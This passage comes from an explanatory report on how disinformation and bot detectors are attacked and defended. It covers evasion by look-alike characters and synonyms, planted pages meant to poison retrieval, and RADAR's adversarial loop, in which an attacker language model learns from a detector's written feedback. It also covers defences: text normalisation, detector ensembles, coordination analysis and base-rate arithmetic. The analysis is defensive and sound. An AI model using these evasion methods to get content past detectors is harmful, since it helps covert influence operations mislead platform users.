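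DiResta was responding to X's announcement in August 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Moon (2026), in *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, reports that 200 of them allegedly focused on opposing AI data centres. According to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), X said these accounts posted in a way that "could manipulate" a legitimate debate, which is a weaker claim than saying that they did. Zhang points out that X didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. The total is believable, since Twitter announced a China-linked network of about the same size in 2019, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how the accounts avoided detection or for how long.

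Platform reports are still useful. In CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, Georgetown researcher Josh Goldstein wrote that Meta's earlier reports contain "some of the strongest attributions in the field". Meta can see technical traces, unavailable to outside researchers, that connect accounts to the people running them.

### Laboratory attacks and their counterparts

The table compares the attacks from earlier experiments with what investigators have found in real operations.

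| Laboratory attack | Closest practice in the field | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Making bots behave like people | Warm-up periods, aged accounts and matching locations | Close, and clearly deliberate |
| Rewriting a story's style or tone | LKM's rewrites for different audiences | Same technique, but probably aimed at readers |
| Adding comments to change a detector's verdict | The Israel-based network's automated comments | Same action, but aimed at reach |
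| Planting pages for AI systems to retrieve | The Pravda network | Pages exist, but researchers dispute the intent |
| Corrupting the labels a model learns from | A China-linked plan for mass reporting | Loose, and only a plan |
| Replacing words until a detector's label changes | The espionage group's tests of its malware | No known case in propaganda |
| Look-alike letters or misspellings | None in these reports | No known case in these reports |
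| Text addressed to a language-model classifier | None in these reports | No known case in these reports |

The attacks with the highest success rates in the laboratory mostly rank near the bottom in real-world use. One reason is that platforms don't show operators the detector scores they would need to refine these attacks. Another is that a successful content attack would often gain them little. Meta removes covert networks for using false identities, whatever they post, so the accounts can be taken down even if their text fools every classifier. An operator with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the accounts.

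The missing cases are weak evidence that nobody runs such attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a fair chance of noticing an operator who used their models to rewrite a text hundreds of times against a filter, and Anthropic did notice the malware group. But neither company would see the same work done with an open-source model on the operator's own computer. Anthropic also says it loses sight of an operation once the content is live. The platform could then see the failed attempts, but they might look like ordinary blocked posts.

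## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No tested defence stops every attack. Checking a story against outside evidence can help more than studying its wording, as long as reliable evidence exists. Comparing accounts can expose a campaign even when every post looks genuine, though it misses small or slow campaigns. All of these methods also flag some honest users, who can make up most of the flagged accounts because they greatly outnumber bots.

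An attacker beats a defence by removing the cue it relies on, so the best cues are the ones that are expensive to remove.

| Defence | Cue | What an attacker must do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacked examples | Wording, including wording from known attacks | Use a kind of change that was missing from the training data | Repeated retraining |
| Normalising the text | Wording, after a program has standardised it | Make a change that survives the clean-up | Extra computing and possible changes of meaning |
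| Checking evidence | Whether reliable sources support the claim | Pick a claim with little coverage, or plant pages about it | A search for every claim, and poor results on breaking news |
| Combining several models | Several different sets of cues | Fool enough of the models at once | More computing, and sometimes more false alarms |
| Detecting coordination | Similar behaviour across accounts | Make the accounts behave differently, or post less | Monitoring of everyone's activity, and false alarms about genuine movements |

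### Cleaning up the text

Normalising a text means converting it to a standard form before a model classifies it. A program can replace Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble, delete invisible characters and correct misspellings. This takes little computing power and counters a very effective attack. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which look-alike and invisible characters cut a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. The program must leave ordinary Russian posts unchanged, for example by converting only words that mix alphabets.

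Correcting letters does nothing about synonyms. AdSent, which rewrites every article in neutral wording, goes further, and Chai and colleagues go further still. They have a language model write several versions of a post with the same meaning, score all of them, and average the scores:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n+1}\left[p(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the detector's estimate that the original post is harmful, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the rewritten versions. Suppose an attacker has reworded a post so that it scores 0.30, below a cut-off of 0.5. If four rewrites score 0.70, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.75, the average of all five scores is 0.64 and the detector flags the post. The rewrites probably lose the wording that the attacker chose to fool the detector.

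The method assumes that the detector correctly labels most phrasings of the same message, which is doubtful for fake news. In the experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, a plain paraphrase by Llama made 35% of lies pass as truthful, so averaging over paraphrases could turn some correct labels into wrong ones. The method also multiplies the computation, since the example needs four rewrites and five classifications for one post.

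### Combining models

Chai and colleagues also average over several detectors. They give more weight to detectors whose scores stay steady across the rewrites, and to versions of the text on which the detectors agree. Another network then adjusts these starting weights, because a detector can be consistently wrong. They report better accuracy under attack in detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

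Combining detectors helps most when they have different weaknesses. *RAID* (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images and tried each attack on the other six. Every attack had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one of those six. Text detectors built on the same language model may share more weaknesses.

The voting rule matters as much as the choice of models. Suppose an altered post has a 60% chance of fooling each of three detectors, each detector wrongly flags 5% of honest posts, and their mistakes are independent.

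| Rule | Altered posts that get through | Honest posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 60% | 5% |
| Flag if at least two of three agree | 65% | 0.7% |
| Flag if any of the three does | 22% | 14% |

A majority vote leaves nearly all honest posts unflagged but misses slightly more altered ones. Flagging a post on any single alarm catches most altered posts but nearly triples the number of honest posts flagged.

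### Training against an attacker that adapts

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a detector's training data. The examples go out of date as attackers change their methods, so Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, trained an attacker and a detector together over five rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. A small language model rewrites 500 real news articles as fakes. In each one it makes a single kind of factual change, such as swapping a name, altering a number, reversing an outcome, inventing a cause or adding a false detail. It also retrieves other real articles as a guide to style.
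2. The detector, built on DeBERTa, searches about 811,000 news articles for the three passages closest in meaning to the article it is judging. It reads them along with the article and estimates how likely the article is to be real.
3. For fakes that the detector caught, a program finds the five words that most influenced the score. A language model then writes an explanation of what gave the fake away and how to revise it. The attacker uses this feedback in the next round.
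4. The detector trains on the 500 fakes and 500 new real articles.

In one example, the real article said that nobody yet knew the cause of an explosion. The attacker's version blamed a badly sealed gas line and cited a city inspector. The written feedback identified the invented cause and the vague source, whereas the attacker would have learned from a score alone only that the fake had failed.

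The table gives the AUC for telling real articles from fakes, as a percentage. Guessing gives 50. Ma and colleagues trained a separate detector against each of three attackers. In the "fixed attacker" column, the attacker didn't learn between rounds.

| Attacker in training | Fixed attacker, with evidence | RADAR, no evidence | RADAR, with evidence | RADAR, with evidence, on GPT-5.3 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
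| Qwen3-4B | 71.36 | 61.65 | 74.18 | 69.20 |
| Gemma3-4B | 68.30 | 59.67 | 75.13 | 69.35 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.90 | 68.43 | 75.58 | 69.59 |

Evidence raised the AUC by 7 to 15 points, more than the 3 to 7 points gained by using an attacker that learned instead of one that didn't. Removing the written feedback lowered the AUC by 1.6 to 3 points. Ma and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment to see how much results vary from run to run, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

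An AUC of 75 is too low for a platform to remove articles automatically. If the scores of real and fake articles followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch only about a quarter of the fakes at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of real articles.

The last column of the table shows results on new fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which had played no part in training. RADAR's scores fell by about five or six points but stayed three to five points above the best of the other training methods. This is good evidence that the detector hadn't just learned the patterns of one small model. The test didn't include a new kind of attack, though. GPT-5.3 Instant used the same method as the attacker in training, adding believable factual errors to neutral news stories, and it got no feedback from the detector.

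Retrieval also depends on finding passages that closely match the article. When the retrieved passages shared little wording with it, evidence made almost no difference, with an AUC of 60.88 compared with 60.92 without it. Closer matches added 9 to 11 points. RADAR's fakes were altered reports of real events, so accurate coverage of the same event was often available. A wholly invented event, or one a few hours old like the accusation against James Talarico, might have no such coverage. RADAR also searched only an archive of real news. A system that searches the open web can retrieve planted pages.

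Another concern is that a language model wrote all the fakes, while the real articles were originals. A detector trained this way could learn to flag text as fake because a machine wrote it, as Su and colleagues found with earlier detectors. Testing RADAR on accurate articles that a chatbot had polished would show whether it has this bias.

### Why resistance to one attack may not extend to another

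Training the toy sentiment classifier on sentences in which "setback" replaces "disaster" would move the weight of "setback" from −0.3 towards −1.6, and that substitution would stop working. But if an attacker writes "dissaster", the word has a weight of zero because it wasn't in the training data. "Growth" then determines the label, and the sentence scores +1.0.

Larger models have a similar weakness. Chai and colleagues note that a defended detector can keep 90% accuracy against one attack and only 10% against another. They attribute this to attackers being able to change letters, words or whole sentences, while most defences cover only one of these. In the CheckThat! contest, the organisers trained a detector on BERT-ATTACK's word replacements, but four of the six teams still made it change every label in the fact-checking task.

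A defence against one attack sometimes helps against others. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* found that AdSent's neutral rewriting also helped against imitations of a publisher's style, probably because tone is part of style. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which studied fake images and video instead of text, found that training on several kinds of attack protected detectors better, including against unfamiliar attacks. The benefit shrank when the attacker and the defender used different data, and in some cases the training made detectors easier to fool. A developer who tests a defence only against the attack used in training will miss these problems.

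### Comparing accounts with one another

Detecting coordination avoids having to judge any single post. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes the assumption behind it, which is that genuine users are usually somewhat different from one another. One common measure of how alike two accounts are is Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of links that two accounts posted. If one account posted 20 links, the other posted 25, and 15 were the same, they posted 30 different links in total and their similarity is 0.5. If they had only one link in common, it would be about 0.02. Analysts can give less weight to widely shared links, since two unconnected people may both post the day's biggest story. An algorithm then connects similar accounts in a network and looks for tightly connected groups. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal,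 Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) reports that keeping each kind of behaviour in its own layer of the network can reveal groups that merging the layers would hide.

In 2022, *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* argued that coordination is hard to disguise because people paid to run fake accounts have little reason to give each one a personality, and every account in a campaign has to push the same message. Cheap language models have weakened the first reason. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites studies of coordinated accounts that adjust their posting times and imitate the language of genuine communities.

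In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors find coordinated campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, posted on 195 public Telegram channels between March and August 2025. They then added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or close timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or left out the links. A detector that compared meaning across languages still found loud campaigns, even translated ones, but missed quiet ones.

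Genuine channels in the same data show why timing and topic are weak clues. About a tenth of forwarded messages went out within roughly two minutes of the original. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the channels published 10,201 messages about the conflict, ten times as many as on a typical day that summer. A detector has to distinguish a campaign from many people reacting to the same event. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also distinguishes deliberate manipulation from collective behaviour that arises by itself.

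Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors on a simulated version of Telegram, where all of them failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Several bot-detection studies also rely on simulated bots and users, and results from those simulations need the same caution.

### Adding up weak signals

An analyst can also add up signs that software wrote the posts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, November 2026) describes a method that uses a model to score each message for AI authorship, then combines the scores by user, period and topic. A small campaign might appear as a few accounts posting many high-scoring messages on one new topic within hours.

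Grimme tested the method by embedding GPT-written messages in real streams of posts. RoBERTa was the best message-scoring model, and the combined scores showed clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the method detected increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics.

Some invented numbers show how this can work when no single post is conclusive. Suppose a model flags 60% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 20% of human ones. If $a$ is the share of posts that AI wrote, the share it flags is

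$$q = 0.20\,(1-a) + 0.60\,a$$

Among 400 human posts on a topic, the model would flag about 80, and the count would rarely exceed 96 by chance. If AI wrote 100 of the 400, the model would flag about 120. Only half of those would be AI-written, so a flag is weak evidence about any one post, but the total is far higher than chance would produce if humans had written all 400. Solving the equation for $a$ gives the correct AI share of 25%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also estimates the AI-written share of a body of text, because researchers doubt that anyone can judge single texts reliably.

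A campaign of ten posts among the 400 would raise the expected count only from 80 to 84, which nobody would notice. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from 2023, similarly found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal campaigns, provided a large amount of artificial content appeared at the same time.

Adding up scores cancels out random errors but not consistent ones. If people discuss a topic in short, formulaic phrases and the model wrongly flags 30% of their posts, 400 human posts will produce 120 flags, as many as the campaign did. Collecting more posts would make the false result look more certain. The classifier that Yang and Menczer tried on fox8 made similar mistakes with very short posts.

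The signal also depends on which model the operator uses. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared replies from nine language models with human replies. On Reddit, eight models differed from people on nearly all of the ten most telling topics and emotions, but the ninth, Apertus-8B, differed on only one.

A rise in AI-written posts during an election doesn't necessarily mean more propaganda, because ordinary voters use chatbots too. Nobody has a complete list of the campaigns active in 2024 to check Grimme's findings against. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for coordination across platforms and avoids claims about who or what wrote a particular message.

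### Why three flags in four can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, 500 of them bots, and its detector catches 86% of bots while wrongly flagging 13% of people. These rates are close to what the LSABRE ensemble achieved under attack. The detector flags 430 bots and 1,235 people, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.86 \times 500}{0.86 \times 500 + 0.13 \times 9{,}500} = \frac{430}{1{,}665} \approx 26\%$$

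On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, 87% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be bots. Its error rates are the same on the platform, but there are 19 people for every bot, so even a modest error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of people while still catching 86% of the bots.

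A second check can help if it relies on different cues. Suppose the platform acts only on flagged accounts that also appear to be coordinating, and this check confirms 80% of the flagged bots and 5% of the flagged people. That leaves 344 bots and about 62 people, so 85% of the remaining accounts are bots, but the platform misses another 86 bots. The gain would be smaller if the two checks made the same mistakes, as they might with an activist who posts constantly alongside friends.

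### Who bears the cost of mistakes?

Users who are wrongly suspended lose an audience and perhaps a source of income. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test, the detector that compared meaning produced false positives unevenly across political perspectives, so a platform that relied on it could unintentionally silence one side of a war more than another.

Detectors may also mistake true news for fake when it is written in an emotional tone. LLaMA flagged far more real stories as fake after a model had rewritten them in a negative tone. Eyewitness accounts of a disaster or an attack are likely to sound emotional, and they often appear before other coverage can confirm them.

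Detecting coordination reduces everyone's privacy, because a platform has to record and compare the behaviour of people who have done nothing wrong. Limiting who can see that data protects users but makes it harder for outsiders to check the platform.

Human review reduces these harms, but it is slow. On a platform of only 10,000 users, spending five minutes on each of the 1,665 flagged accounts would take about 139 hours. Wei and colleagues suggest reserving the most resource-intensive checks for high-risk cases and sending ambiguous or serious cases to human reviewers. They also recommend recording how each decision was made so that auditors can trace mistakes. Reviewers need more than the text, such as an account's history and the evidence for its claims, because serious-sounding rewrites fooled people too in Chen and Shu's experiment.

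How certain a platform should be depends on what it plans to do. If a flag is right with probability $p$, a correct action does an amount of good $B$, and a mistaken one does an amount of harm $C$, acting on the flag does more good than harm only when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C$$

At 26%, acting is worthwhile only if a mistake does less than about a third as much harm as a correct action does good. Automatic suspension is unlikely to pass that test. Asking the account holder to complete a verification step might pass, because it takes a genuine user only a few minutes.

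Labels do less damage than removal because readers can still see the post and the platform can easily withdraw the label. But labelling all 1,665 accounts as bots would publicly mislabel 1,235 people, and a mistaken "false" label could discredit an accurate report. A safer label would state only what the platform had observed, such as "40 new accounts posted this link within an hour", which would be true even if real people ran all 40.
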